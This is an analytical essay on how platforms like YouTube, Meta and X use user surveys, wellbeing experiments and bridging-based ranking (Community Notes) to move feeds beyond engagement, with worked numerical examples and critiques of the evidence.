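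Goodrow concedes that not all watch time is equal, and mentions nights when he stayed up watching random videos instead of learning a language or improving his cooking. YouTube therefore asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and asks those who give a low or high rating to explain why. Only videos with four or five stars count toward what it calls *valued watchtime*. A model trained on the survey answers predicts ratings for everyone. YouTube checks the predictions against some answers held back from training, but the post gives no accuracy figures.

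In a hypothetical example, a viewer is predicted to watch ten minutes of a rambling video, with a 30% chance of giving it four or five stars, and five minutes of a cooking lesson, with an 80% chance. The rambling video ranks higher by expected watch time. If expected valued watchtime is the predicted minutes multiplied by the chance of a high rating, the lesson ranks higher, with four minutes to the rambling video's three. YouTube hasn't published how it combines the two predictions. Valued watchtime resembles the "unregretted user-seconds" that Musk announced for X four years later, except that YouTube described a way to measure its metric.

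YouTube kept its older signals when it added surveys. The 2021 post lists clicks, watch time, shares, likes and dislikes alongside survey answers and says their importance varies by user. YouTube's current guide for creators gives the algorithm two goals: to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to "maximize long-term viewer satisfaction". The guide lists survey responses along with signals such as searches, likes, comments and skipped recommendations.

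In September 2026, Todd Beaupré, YouTube's director of growth and discovery, discussed the recommendation system on one of the company's own channels. According to PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says*, he described its objective as long-term value, which YouTube judges by whether people return and feel that the platform delivered value. He said surveys help separate satisfaction from time spent, for instance when someone sits through a video waiting for a payoff that never comes. He also said the weights differ between people and devices, and change over time for the same person. PPC Land notes that the interviewer was a YouTube employee and that the company released no supporting data.

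The account is plausible, but outsiders cannot check its main claim. If every weight varies, they cannot tell whether survey answers decide the order of many recommendations or hardly any.

YouTube acknowledges that its surveys can favor false videos. Goodrow writes that someone may be very satisfied by a video claiming that the Earth is flat. For news and science, the company therefore has human evaluators rate how trustworthy and how harmful videos are, trains a model on their ratings, and gives the model's output priority over clicks, watch time and surveys. After YouTube began demoting "borderline" videos, such as those claiming the Earth is flat, in 2019, American viewers spent 70% less time on the ones it recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. Satisfaction surveys couldn't have produced this drop, because people who watch flat-Earth videos often like them.

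### Buttons as a second kind of stated preference

Viewers can also state preferences outside surveys. In one guide, YouTube lists ways to remove an unwanted recommendation, delete videos from the watch history, pause the history and choose topics. Its current guide for creators includes "not interested" among the signals that YouTube's system learns from.

The practitioners at the workshop found such controls useful but neglected. On most platforms, at most a few percent of people use any control other than the follow button. Onboarding, prompts and better placement can increase use, and one platform raised participation as much as tenfold.

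Low use of a setting doesn't mean that people are content with the default. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, disclosed in a court case, 0.72% of users hid like counts when they had to switch the option on themselves, while 35% left it on when Meta switched it on for them. Users were free to choose in both cases, so neither figure is strong evidence of how many prefer to have like counts hidden. It would be equally risky to infer that people like what they see because they rarely press "not interested".

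Users rarely press feedback buttons, but the few presses are informative. In 2022, Facebook trained a model to predict when someone would dismiss a post with the small X in its corner, and used its predictions in ranking. "Worth your time" answers improved by 3.3%, answers on whether posts led to useful political discussion improved by 4.3%, and inflammatory viral content fell by 8 to 10%. These gains are larger than those from most ranking terms based on surveys, and the signal takes no extra work to collect.

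Anyone can press a feedback button at any time, including people who want to bury an opponent's posts. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 study of Twitter users who reported posts to help their own account or cause. Some platforms respond by capping the effect of such signals or by giving users trust scores. Companies also change the buttons for their own reasons. According to PPC Land, YouTube replaced the dislike button on its short videos with a heart in June 2026, which removed an easy way to object.

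### Meta's question about interests

In January 2026, Meta described the survey it uses in ranking Facebook Reels. Each day, it picks some viewing sessions at random and asks users, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta weights the thousands of daily answers to correct for non-response, converts each one to a yes or a no, and trains its model to predict whether the answer is yes.

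The company had previously inferred people's interests from behaviour with rules of thumb. It compared these with the new model on three measures.

| | Old rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Precision: share of predicted matches that were real | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall: share of real matches that the method found | 45.4% | 66.1% |
| Accuracy: share of all predictions that were right | 59.5% | 71.5% |

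Each row has to be read separately, because a method can be accurate without being precise. Meta doesn't report what share of the rated videos matched the viewer's interests, but the three measures together imply about 39%. At that rate, the old rules would have picked out about 369 of 1,000 rated videos, of which 178 were real matches. The survey model would have picked out 411, of which 260 were real matches. A method that answered "no match" every time would be right for 61% of videos, slightly more often than the old rules, but would never find anything to recommend.

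The old rules were poor, and the new model is clearly better but still wrong about more than a third of the videos it selects. The old rules were also easy to beat. They were one company's heuristics for interests, and their failure doesn't show that a good model of engagement would do as badly.

Reels uses the predicted survey answer in two places. When the system gathers candidate videos, the prediction helps it find ones on subjects that a person cares about. The final ranking formula combines the prediction with other inputs, giving videos with high predicted interest what Meta calls a "modest boost" and lowering the scores of those with low predicted interest.

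Meta then ran an A/B test on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of Meta's content rules fell by 0.34%. The company also reports better retention, but gives no figure, and says the feed now shows more niche videos and fewer that are merely popular.

The changes in ratings are probably relative, so a rise of 5.4% would take 40 high answers out of 100 to about 42. Meta trained the model to predict these answers, so their improvement shows that the predictions work on live users, but not that people are better off by some other standard. The rise in engagement is more interesting, because Meta could have expected to lose some engagement by giving weight to something else. But the account doesn't give the length of the test or the actions it counted, and novelty alone might lift engagement for a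 while.

A question about interests can also miss harm. Cunningham and colleagues note that diet videos may be fine for many people but harmful in large numbers to someone with an eating disorder. That person could truthfully answer that such a video matches her interests a great deal. The tiny change in rule violations fits this, since whether a video suits the viewer has little to do with whether it does harm.

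### Asking people whether they will come back

Between December 2024 and January 2025, Bakhshi and colleagues compared the interest question with two others. These were "Was this video worth your time?" and a question about how likely people were to "return to [platform] to view more posts like this", which they named *retentive relevance*. They collected almost 200,000 answers from users of a personalized video feed in 18 countries.

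The researchers tested which survey answer best predicts whether someone will return the next day. They started with a model that used 28 days of past activity, the current day's use, details of the video and demographics, then added one survey answer at a time.

| Model | Accuracy, all users | Accuracy, users with little history |
|---|---|---|
| No survey answer | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| + likely to return | 83.0% | 76.0% |
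| + worth your time | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| + matches interests | 78.2% | 73.1% |

Only the survey question about returning made a significant difference. It helps most with people who have little history on a platform. Among them, an answer of "very likely" raised the predicted chance of a return by 8.3 percentage points, more than any like, comment or share did.

Five points is a surprisingly large gain for one answer about one video, and part of it may have nothing to do with the video. Someone who loves the app will say "very likely" after almost any video, and someone who is about to delete it will say "very unlikely". Their answers would predict very well whether they return, but wouldn't help a ranker choose which video to show. Past activity captures some of this difference between people, but not a recent change in how someone feels about the app. Comparing the same person's answers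 about different videos would help to separate the effect of the video from the person's general attitude to the app.

The interest question's poor result here is consistent with Meta's report that the question improved retention on Reels. A single answer may be too weak to predict whether one person returns the next day, even if a feed with many better-matched videos brings slightly more people back.

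To use the answers in ranking, the researchers trained a simple model to predict them for every video. They left out the neutral answers, which made the predictions worse. The ranking then changes only where the model is fairly sure:

- If the predicted chance of a positive answer is above 0.76, the video gets a fixed boost.
- If it is below 0.38, the video loses some fraction of the difference between 0.38 and the prediction.
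- Anything in between keeps its score.

The two example posts show how cautious this adjustment is. Suppose the predicted chance that the viewer says she'll return for more posts like A is 0.7, and for posts like B it is 0.3. A falls in the middle zone, so its score stays at 0.25. B loses at most 0.08 points, so it still scores at least 0.71. The order could change only if A's prediction passed 0.76 and its boost were at least 0.46.

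The team tested the method on live users for 14 days.

| Measure | Change (with 95% margin) |
|---|---|
| Visits per user | +0.030% (±0.026) |
| Likes | +0.169% (±0.100) |
| Skipped videos | −0.188% (±0.085) |
| Reported content | −1.36% (±0.11) |
| "Not interested" presses | −2.6% (±1.3) |

(The paper labels these changes both as percentages and as percentage points. Visits per user can't change by percentage points, so percentages are the likelier reading.)

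The effect on visits is tiny, at three extra visits for every 10,000, with a margin of error from less than one to almost six. That would matter to a company with a billion users, but it is far smaller than the five-point gain in predicting who will return, which is a much easier task than getting people to return. The results include only statistically significant changes, so any measure that didn't change significantly is missing.

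Complaints changed far more than visits did, which is decent evidence that the adjusted feed contained fewer videos that people actively disliked. Some of the change in complaints follows from the design, since the model's inputs include signs of negative feedback. Bakhshi and colleagues say that two weeks of data and predictions of next-day returns don't establish any longer-run value to users.

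### Whether the survey replaces engagement or refines it

The companies argue that asking people what they want is good for both users and the business, because people come back to a feed that gives them what they want. Bakhshi and colleagues write that this approach can resolve "longstanding trade-offs between growth and responsibility". The Reels test supports this argument, since both ratings and engagement improved. YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos also supports it, since the change eventually raised watch time. Cunningham and colleagues recount that YouTube gave up 20% of its views in 2012 and later reported better retention.

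Tom Cunningham described the underlying logic in *Ranking by engagement* (2023), a year before the workshop paper. He argues that platforms care mainly about long-run retention and treat engagement as a means to it, so they would give up a lot of engagement for more daily users. Most publicly traded platforms report only one non-financial figure to investors each quarter, the number of active users.

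If that is right, adding a survey term helps the ranking formula serve its existing purpose better. The term doesn't measure engagement directly, but the company can keep the same launch tests and team goals. Retentive relevance is the clearest example. Its designers value the survey question because it predicts a behaviour, and they fault the "worth your time" question for failing to predict that behaviour.

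The wording of the survey question also matters. "How likely are you to return?" measures what people expect to do, which may differ from what they approve of. A person may know that she will be back tomorrow night for more gossip clips and wish that she wouldn't. She would truthfully answer "very likely" to that question and "barely" to the one about worth. Ranking by predicted returns would push the clips up her feed, while ranking by predicted worth would push them down. Across users, answers to the two questions had a correlation of 0.63, so they usually agree, but many users could still answer the two differently.

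This is a new form of the habit problem in Agarwal and colleagues' model of return visits. A survey could have provided the independent check that their method lacked, but not if it was chosen because it predicts visits, since it will then tend to share any flaws that visits have as a measure.

There is also reason to discount the companies' examples of satisfaction and retention rising together. A platform can try many survey questions, keep those whose answers correlate with retention, and launch only the changes that don't reduce it. This selection would produce such examples even if satisfaction and retention often conflicted. They did conflict in Facebook's experiment with posts that users called "bad for the world", and the company put visits first.

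The surveys are still useful, since fewer reported videos and better-matched recommendations are worth having even if a company wants them to improve retention. YouTube's valued watchtime goes further than Meta's question about returning, because viewers judge the video and the time they rate poorly doesn't count. But if YouTube also judges success largely by whether people return, as Beaupré says, the ratings can shape the feed only to the extent that they don't reduce retention.

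To measure how much this constraint harms its users, a company could rank one group's videos by predicted returns and another group's by predicted worth for a year, then ask both groups whether they were glad of the time they had spent. If the companies are right, the answers should hardly differ.

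## Wellbeing surveys and the 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram

The surveys that YouTube and Meta use in ranking are about single videos. The 2021 problem list called for recommenders to aim at users' wellbeing, which is a much broader goal, since someone can rate every video highly and still be unhappy with how she spends her evenings. Around the 2020 US election, Meta and outside academics ran some of the largest experiments to date on how Facebook and Instagram affect their users. One of these experiments measured users' emotional state.

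### Questions about a post, a platform and a life

Surveys about wellbeing differ mainly in how much they cover. An *item question* is about one post or video, such as "Was this video worth your time?" A *platform question* is about recent experience of an app as a whole. For example, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) asked users about their previous two weeks with four questions from the Neely Social Media Index, an ongoing survey of people's experiences on social media.

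A *life question* is about how a person is doing in general. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) asked people how much of the time during the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

Questions about users' lives come closest to the goals in the 2021 list, but they are hard to use in a ranking score, partly because answers are rare and change slowly. A user who answered once a month would give twelve answers a year, compared with many thousands of records of what she watched and skipped. Each answer also covers several weeks, so the feed may have changed a lot before the answer reflects it.

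A ranking term also has to differ between posts to change their order. Posts A and B from the first section score 0.25 and 0.79 when comments are weighted at 15. Suppose a model predicts that the viewer has a 62.01% chance of reporting a good month if she sees A now and a 62.00% chance if she sees B. To put A first, the platform would have to give this prediction a weight of more than 5,400 (0.54 ÷ 0.0001). With that weight, a prediction error of 0.1 percentage points would change a post's score by 5.4, ten times the original 0.54 gap between the posts, so the order of the feed would mostly reflect the model's errors.

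The platform would also have trouble learning to make such predictions. One survey answer covers everything a person saw during the month, and the feed chose those posts based on her past behaviour. If unhappy people watch more sad videos, sad videos will be correlated with bad months, whether the videos made people unhappy or unhappy people looked for them. A company can separate the two by randomizing what people see, but only for broad changes to the feed, because the effect of one post is far too small to measure.

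Asking people how they feel right after a video avoids most of these problems, but the question is again about a single item. Researchers can't tell from the answers whether people spend too many hours watching, even if each hour is pleasant.

YouTube, Meta and Kuaishou have published descriptions of how they use survey questions about individual items in ranking, but none of them mentions using answers to questions about users' lives as a ranking target. Some platform may have tried this, since companies keep much of their ranking private. Facebook's 2018 change came closest in its stated purpose, but the new score counted comments and reactions, not reports of wellbeing.

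### Paying people to leave

Survey questions about people's lives are more useful for judging a whole platform. Meta's researchers and unpaid outside academics jointly ran the US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study. The academics had the final say over the analysis plan, the analysis and the text of the papers, and Meta couldn't block publication.

As part of this project, Allcott and colleagues paid people to deactivate their accounts. The main sample was 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults in the US who had spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay away for the six weeks before the election, and offered the rest $25 to stay away for only the first of those weeks. The experiment therefore measured the effect of staying away for the other five weeks. During those five weeks, about 90% of the comparison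 group used the platform on a given day, compared with 15 to 20% of the group offered $150.

The researchers scored each answer to the three life questions from 0 ("never") to 4 ("all of the time"), reversed the scores for depression and anxiety, and combined the three into an index of emotional state. Leaving Facebook improved the index by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Facebook result remained statistically significant after a correction for the project's many other outcomes, but the Instagram result did not.

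These effects are small and would move a typical user from the 50th percentile of emotional state to about the 52nd. Averaged over both platforms and all three feelings, the change is equivalent to about 4 in 100 people saying they feel happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Psychological interventions such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness improve wellbeing by 0.27 SD on average, so leaving Facebook helped about 22% as much and leaving Instagram about 15% as much.

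Small average effects can still matter when a platform has billions of users, and some groups may be affected more than others. Women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram improved by 0.111 SD, while the benefit of leaving Facebook was larger for people over 35. Allcott and colleagues didn't register these comparisons in advance, so they are more suggestive than conclusive. Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the experiment, which is another reason for caution.

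The researchers also tracked phone use for some participants. Those who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on its app, but their total time on apps fell by only 9 minutes. Those who left Instagram moved all of their 20 minutes a day to other apps. The experiment therefore mostly compared Facebook and Instagram with other apps, including TikTok and YouTube, which also rank by engagement. If all these feeds harm people in similar ways, the measured effects would leave out much of that harm.

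The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of ranking either, because people who left lost access to the whole platform. A platform can apparently make people feel worse without ranking anything. In earlier work, Luca Braghieri and colleagues estimated that Facebook's spread through American colleges in 2004 and 2005, when the site had no news feed, worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations.

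Using Facebook can also benefit people in ways that a measure of mood would miss. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports both effects from another experiment. A feed optimized only for wellbeing might therefore leave its users less informed.

The 2021 problem list relied on a study that linked Facebook use to later declines in wellbeing. Allcott and colleagues tested such non-experimental methods on their own data. The resulting estimates differed from the experimental ones in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign. Their experiment supports the list's general concern about social media, but it also shows why correlations between use and wellbeing are weak evidence for a claim about ranking.

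A company could use wellbeing questions to compare two versions of its feed if it surveyed enough people. As a rule of thumb, an 80% chance of detecting an effect requires 16 divided by the square of the effect, in standard deviations (SD), people in each group. Detecting an effect of 0.06 SD, the effect of leaving Facebook, takes about 4,400 people per group. Detecting a ranking change with a tenth of that effect would take about 440,000 per group. Surveying the same people before and after the change reduces these numbers somewhat. Meta's test of its interest question on Reels included more than 10 million users, so it could run a test this large, but it would have to persuade hundreds of thousands of users to answer and wait weeks or months for the result.

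### Three months in chronological order

A second experiment from the same project changed the ranking while people stayed on the platforms. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned consenting Facebook and Instagram users to either a reverse-chronological feed or the usual algorithmic one. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020.

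Participants with the chronological feed spent about 21% less time on the platforms than those with the algorithmic feed. This figure is calculated from Moody College of Communication's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, which reports that the algorithmic group spent 73% more time each day than the average monthly user in the US, and the chronological group 37% more (1.37 ÷ 1.73 ≈ 0.79). The chronological group spent some of that time on other platforms, with an extra 2.2 hours on TikTok and 5.6 hours on YouTube over the study, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.

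The change also affected what people saw, and it was not a simple improvement:

| Type of content | Change in the chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Political content | more, on both platforms |
| Content from untrustworthy sources | more, on both platforms |
| Uncivil content or slurs | less, on Facebook |
| Content from moderate friends and sources with mixed audiences | more, on Facebook |

The drop in uncivil content agrees with Milli and colleagues' finding that Twitter's algorithm favoured angry posts. Facebook's ranking also demotes untrustworthy sources, and a chronological feed removes these demotions along with the predictions of engagement, which may explain the rise in untrustworthy content.

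Guess and colleagues found that the changes to participants' feeds had no significant effect on affective polarization, polarization over issues, political knowledge or other key attitudes. In a related Facebook experiment, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) reduced what 23,377 users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. The participants saw less uncivil language and more content from sources on the other side, but none of eight measures of attitudes changed measurably.

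Together, these experiments are good evidence that a few months with a different feed don't make an individual user much less polarized. They measured political outcomes, so they provide little evidence about how ranking affects wellbeing.

### The feed that changed during the study

In September 2024, *Science* published an objection to the chronological-feed study, which had appeared in the same journal. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Facebook had made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its ordinary feed around the election, many of them meant to slow false claims of voter fraud. The comparison group had therefore used an emergency version of the feed for part of the study, and the original paper didn't report this.

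Most of the 63 changes are still secret, but a leaked memo from the congressional committee that investigated the attack on the US Capitol describes twelve. In *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (2024), Jackson, who helped write the memo, explains how some of them worked. Facebook's software estimated how likely a post was to be hate speech or incitement, and the company reduced the post's distribution by the same percentage, so a post rated 60% likely lost 60% of its distribution. The company also demoted news publishers with low quality ratings. It turned several of these measures off in late November or December, and briefly turned them back on after the attack on 6 January 2021.

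Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset to examine the news that Facebook users saw before, during and after the experiment. From the election until early March, untrustworthy sources' share of news views was about 24% lower than before. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. The emergency changes might therefore explain a considerable part of that gap.

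With the chronological feed's share of untrustworthy content set at 100, the algorithmic feed's share was 59. If the emergency changes had lowered that share by 24% throughout the study, it would have been about 78 without them (59 ÷ 0.76), and the gap would have been 22% instead of 41%. This estimate is rough. The true correction could be smaller, because the study began almost six weeks before the election, or larger, if a surge of false election claims hid part of the changes' effect. The two teams also defined untrustworthy sources differently. The ordinary algorithm may still have shown less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed, but how much less is uncertain.

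The original researchers stood by their methods and results in a reply published alongside the objection. According to Jackson's summary, they noted that they had warned against reading the findings as simply as Meta did. They had also acknowledged in the paper that a different ranking system might produce different results. That is a fair defence against the charge of overclaiming, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because readers didn't know that the system had changed during the study. Courthouse News reports that Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the researchers hadn't discussed them widely.

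Critics wrote that work of this kind gave companies control over how variables were coded. Two of the project's academics rejected that description in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work* (González-Bailón and Lazer, 2025). *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* countered that none of the original papers had explicitly mentioned Meta's break-glass changes to the feed. Both sides could be right about their main point, since the academics may have had full control over the analysis while Meta, for its own reasons, altered the feed they were analysing.

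The dispute also affects how to interpret the null result for polarization. If the emergency feed was less inflammatory than the ordinary engagement feed, the experiment compared a chronological feed with an unusually mild algorithmic one, and the ordinary feed might have polarized people more. This problem affects the deactivation experiment much less, because its participants could return to the platforms on 4 November, just after the election.

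The episode also bears on whether feeds can move away from engagement. If the 24% drop was mostly due to the emergency changes, Facebook could considerably reduce the share of untrustworthy news and chose not to keep doing so. Some employees have claimed that it ended the measures to protect growth. Jackson adds that Facebook dropped some limits on groups after an internal study found a steep trade-off between the groups' growth and reducing harm.

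### Why the null result doesn't cover creators

Both experiments changed the feeds of only a small sample of users. Publishers and political parties had no reason to change what they posted, because almost all their readers still had the algorithmic feed. Participants with the chronological feed therefore still saw posts written to do well in the algorithmic one.

Suppose a party's page has a million followers, 100 of whom are in the chronological group. Attacks on opponents reach twice as many followers as policy posts, so the party posts mostly attacks. During the experiment, the 100 participants see those attacks in chronological order, and the party loses almost nothing by continuing to post them. If Facebook switched all million followers to chronological order, attacks would lose their advantage in reach, and the party might post something else. The experiment measures the effect of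 reordering the participants' feeds, but it can't measure how the party would respond if everyone's feed changed.

Creators might post differently if a whole platform stopped rewarding engagement. Economists call this a *general equilibrium* effect, and Milli and colleagues note that the study by Guess and colleagues doesn't cover it. Polish and Spanish political parties told Facebook that they had adapted their posts to the 2018 ranking, which suggests that the effect matters, but nobody has measured its size. A company could do so by switching the feed for an entire country or language community and comparing what people post there with what people post elsewhere.

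Years of algorithmic recommendations had also shaped which accounts participants followed, so the algorithm probably still had some influence on their chronological feeds, as Gauthier and colleagues found on X.

### Newer evidence on feeds and wellbeing

The 2020 results may not apply to current feeds. Munger points out in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that Instagram made its feed far more algorithmic in the summer of 2021, in response to TikTok. The experiment therefore compared the chronological feed with a less algorithmic feed than the one Instagram users have now.

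Little of the newer evidence separates the effects of feed design from the effects of using social media at all. The audit by Milli and colleagues does so only for momentary feelings, which may not translate into lower wellbeing over a month. In the most direct test so far, Stray and colleagues gave people alternative feeds for six months and found no detectable effect on wellbeing, though answers to the platform questions got slightly worse, by 0.038 SD. However, their software could change feeds only on desktop computers, and most people use social media mainly on their phones, so participants probably still saw the ordinary ranking much of the time.

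## Community Notes: choosing notes by agreement across divides

A feed can give each user what they want and still harm users as a group. Milli and colleagues simulated a Twitter feed ranked by users' stated preferences, and it dropped posts from the other political side. *Bridging-based ranking* is meant to avoid this by taking into account who approves of an item as well as how many people do. Its largest deployment is Community Notes on X, where it is used to select explanatory notes for misleading posts, not to order the feed.

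### Approval from people who usually disagree

Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, define the goal of bridging as increasing "mutual understanding and trust across divides", which leaves room for productive conflict as well as cooperation. Platforms cannot measure trust directly, so a ranking system needs a proxy for it. They consider *diverse approval* a particularly promising proxy. By this measure, an item counts as bridging when people who normally disagree respond well to it.

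Suppose 100 left-wing and 100 right-wing users see two posts. The first gets 90 likes from the left and 10 from the right, and the second gets 45 from each. Ranking by total likes puts the first post ahead, 100 to 90. A simple bridging score could instead rank each post by the lower of its approval rates from the two groups, which puts the second post ahead, 45% to 10%.

The Community Notes method resembles that of Polis, an online consultation tool used in Taiwan, which groups participants by how they vote on each other's comments and then highlights the comments that all the groups support. Both differ from showing people more posts from the other side. Ovadya and Thorburn doubt that approach because some research suggests that indiscriminate exposure to opponents makes relations worse.

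*Bridging-Based Ranking*, a policy brief from Harvard's Ash Center, argues that bridging should replace engagement as the default. It rejects chronological feeds as the alternative because they reward whoever posts the most.

### Objections to bridging

Critics worry that bridging favours bland content. A puppy video can win approval from everyone without improving political debate, and creators might learn to produce what Ovadya and Thorburn call "bridging-bait". Ovadya and Thorburn reasonably reply that diverse approval is only one signal, which a platform should combine with others that reward depth, but they list the choice of those signals as an open question. The problem is smaller for Community Notes because a note competes only with other notes on the same post, although a bland note may still be chosen over a more direct one.

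Bridging might also suppress justified anger. Some critics argue that destructive conflict can drive social change, and that nobody should try to build bridges to groups that don't respect human rights. Ovadya and Thorburn answer that bridging is meant to improve conflict rather than end it, and that people can respond well to a post they disagree with. They add that engagement ranking already shapes political conflict and rarely faces the same scrutiny. Their defence is good when a minority argues its case in terms its opponents can respect, but weaker when someone makes a true accusation that most people don't want to hear, because the post would still score badly.

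The opposite error is also possible. If people on the left and the right share a prejudice against a third group, a post expressing it would earn diverse approval. Ovadya and Thorburn concede this and suggest that a system may need limits on what it bridges.

The result also depends on which divide the system measures. Librarians and people who like fishing may have different tastes, but a post that both enjoy does nothing to bridge a political divide, and a system that bridges one divide may deepen another. Ovadya and Thorburn recommend using a broad set of measures and checking them against the original goal. Community Notes uses a much simpler method, estimating a single dimension of disagreement from its own data.

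Giving weight to bridging in a feed means giving less weight to engagement. Nobody knew in 2023 how much platforms would lose by doing this. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge later tested bridging on whole feeds.

### How the algorithm picks a note

Twitter started Community Notes in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, usually with a link to a source, and other volunteers rate the notes. Under an early rule, a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful", so a large enough group could get any note it liked approved.

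Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the bridging algorithm that Twitter adopted instead. It adapts *matrix factorization*, a method that recommender systems use to predict how someone will rate a film. Each rating counts as 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" or 0 for "not helpful", and the model predicts it from four parts:

predicted rating = average + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

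- The *average* reflects how often people call notes helpful in general.
- The *rater term* is high for people who are generous with their ratings.
- The *viewpoints* are positive or negative numbers. If a rater and a note have the same sign, the predicted rating goes up, and if the signs differ, it goes down.
- The *note term* is whatever helpfulness remains after the other parts have explained as much as they can.

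The model receives no data on anyone's politics. Fitting finds the numbers that best reproduce all the ratings at once, so people who rate the same notes the same way end up with similar viewpoints. It also penalizes large numbers, with a penalty five times as high for the note term as for a viewpoint (0.15 against 0.03). The model therefore attributes support to shared viewpoint wherever it can. Twitter published a note if its note term was at least 0.40.

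In an invented example, 90 left-wing raters with a viewpoint of −1 and 10 right-wing raters with a viewpoint of +1 rate two notes. The average is 0.2, and all the rater terms are zero.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" ratings from the left | 72 of 90 | 90 of 90 |
| "Helpful" ratings from the right | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Share of all ratings | 80% | 90% |
| Note's viewpoint | 0 | −0.5 |
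| Note term | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Published under the 84% rule | no | yes |
| Published under the bridging rule | yes | no |

For note B, the model predicts 0.2 + 0.3 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1 for a left-wing rater and 0.2 + 0.3 + (1 × −0.5) = 0 for a right-wing one, which matches the ratings exactly. The note term shows how a rater with a viewpoint of zero, halfway between the camps, would rate the note compared with the average. The size of each camp doesn't matter here, so the left's nine-to-one majority gains it nothing. (The table ignores the penalties. With them, the note terms would be about 0.43 and 0.24, and the outcome would be the same.)

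The 2022 version ran the model twice. After the first run, it dropped raters whose early ratings had matched the provisional result less than 66% of the time, along with people who had written poor notes. This removed about half of all raters. This filter kept out careless and hostile raters, but also gave people who wanted influence a reason to rate notes the way they expected others to.

X still describes the rule as agreement among contributors "from different points of view", and publishes both the code and the ratings. The threshold is still typically 0.40, according to *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a study by Stanford researchers and X's Community Notes team. The model still gives each person just one viewpoint number, which usually corresponds to political orientation. Selvam and colleagues warn that with more numbers, the model might start bridging differences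 in writing style or humour. But with only one, it has no protection against a note that people on both the left and the right like for another shared reason, such as nationality.

### Whether the notes inform people and are accurate

Wojcik and colleagues tested the algorithm by showing Twitter users potentially misleading posts with or without a note. In a December 2021 survey, notes chosen by the bridging model made people 41% less likely to agree with the post. Notes chosen by the 84% rule made them 22% less likely to agree, no better than the full set of notes tested. The team used this survey to choose the algorithm, so the 41% figure may be too high. In a new survey in April 2022, the bridging model's notes made people 26% less likely to agree, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans.

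Agreement among contributors was only partly reflected in the public's ratings. Nearly 80% of Democrats found the selected notes helpful, but only about half of Republicans did. The bridging model still improved on the 84% rule by about ten percentage points among Republicans and three among Democrats.

These surveys measured whether a note changed people's minds, which a persuasive false note could also do, so they don't show whether notes are accurate. In a 2024 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, Allen and colleagues put the accuracy of notes about COVID-19 vaccination at 97%. That figure covers only one subject, and contributors could draw on a great deal of published medical research about it.

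*Fact-check?* (2026) covers a wider range of subjects, examining 19,042 posts that users had asked Grok, X's language model, to verify. Contributors had written critical notes on 25.4% of the posts Grok rated false and 10.0% of those it rated true. X displayed 27.5% of the notes in the first group and 15.5% in the second. Together, these rates imply that about 7% of the posts rated false and 1.6% of those rated true had a visible note.

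The algorithm therefore seems to favour notes on false posts, as it should. Not all the notes on "true" posts are mistakes, since 37.4% of those displayed addressed framing, missing context or side details and didn't dispute the main claim. Grok also makes errors, so the comparison isn't enough to determine how many of the remaining notes were wrong.

*Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) points out that contributors frequently rely on professional fact-checkers. If platforms use notes as a reason to stop paying fact-checkers, the notes may get worse.

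### Few notes, and late ones

By January 2025, contributors had written 1.85 million notes and rated them 126.9 million times. About 60% of the ratings were "helpful", but Selvam and colleagues found that only 7.9% of the notes had earned "helpful" status. Another 4.0% had been rejected, and 88.1% still needed more ratings. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) cites a higher publication rate of about 11.5%.

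A low rate isn't necessarily a failure, because several people may write notes on one post, and some notes argue that no note is needed. Wojcik and colleagues also made the algorithm strict because they considered publishing a bad note worse than missing a good one.

But the algorithm also fails to publish notes that readers need. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a non-profit that studies disinformation, says in a summary of its research that accurate, well-sourced notes about politically charged events frequently went unpublished. Wojcik and colleagues had warned in 2022 that a system that needs agreement across parties could end up working well mainly on trivial topics. In this version of the blandness objection, the most divisive false claims are the least likely to get a visible note.

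Posts that are harder to fact-check are also less likely to get a visible note. In *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026), 9.3% of the easiest posts to fact-check got one, compared with 5.0% of the hardest. Raters may be reluctant to spend time checking a complicated note, and the algorithm can't distinguish a note that few people bothered to check from one that few people found useful.

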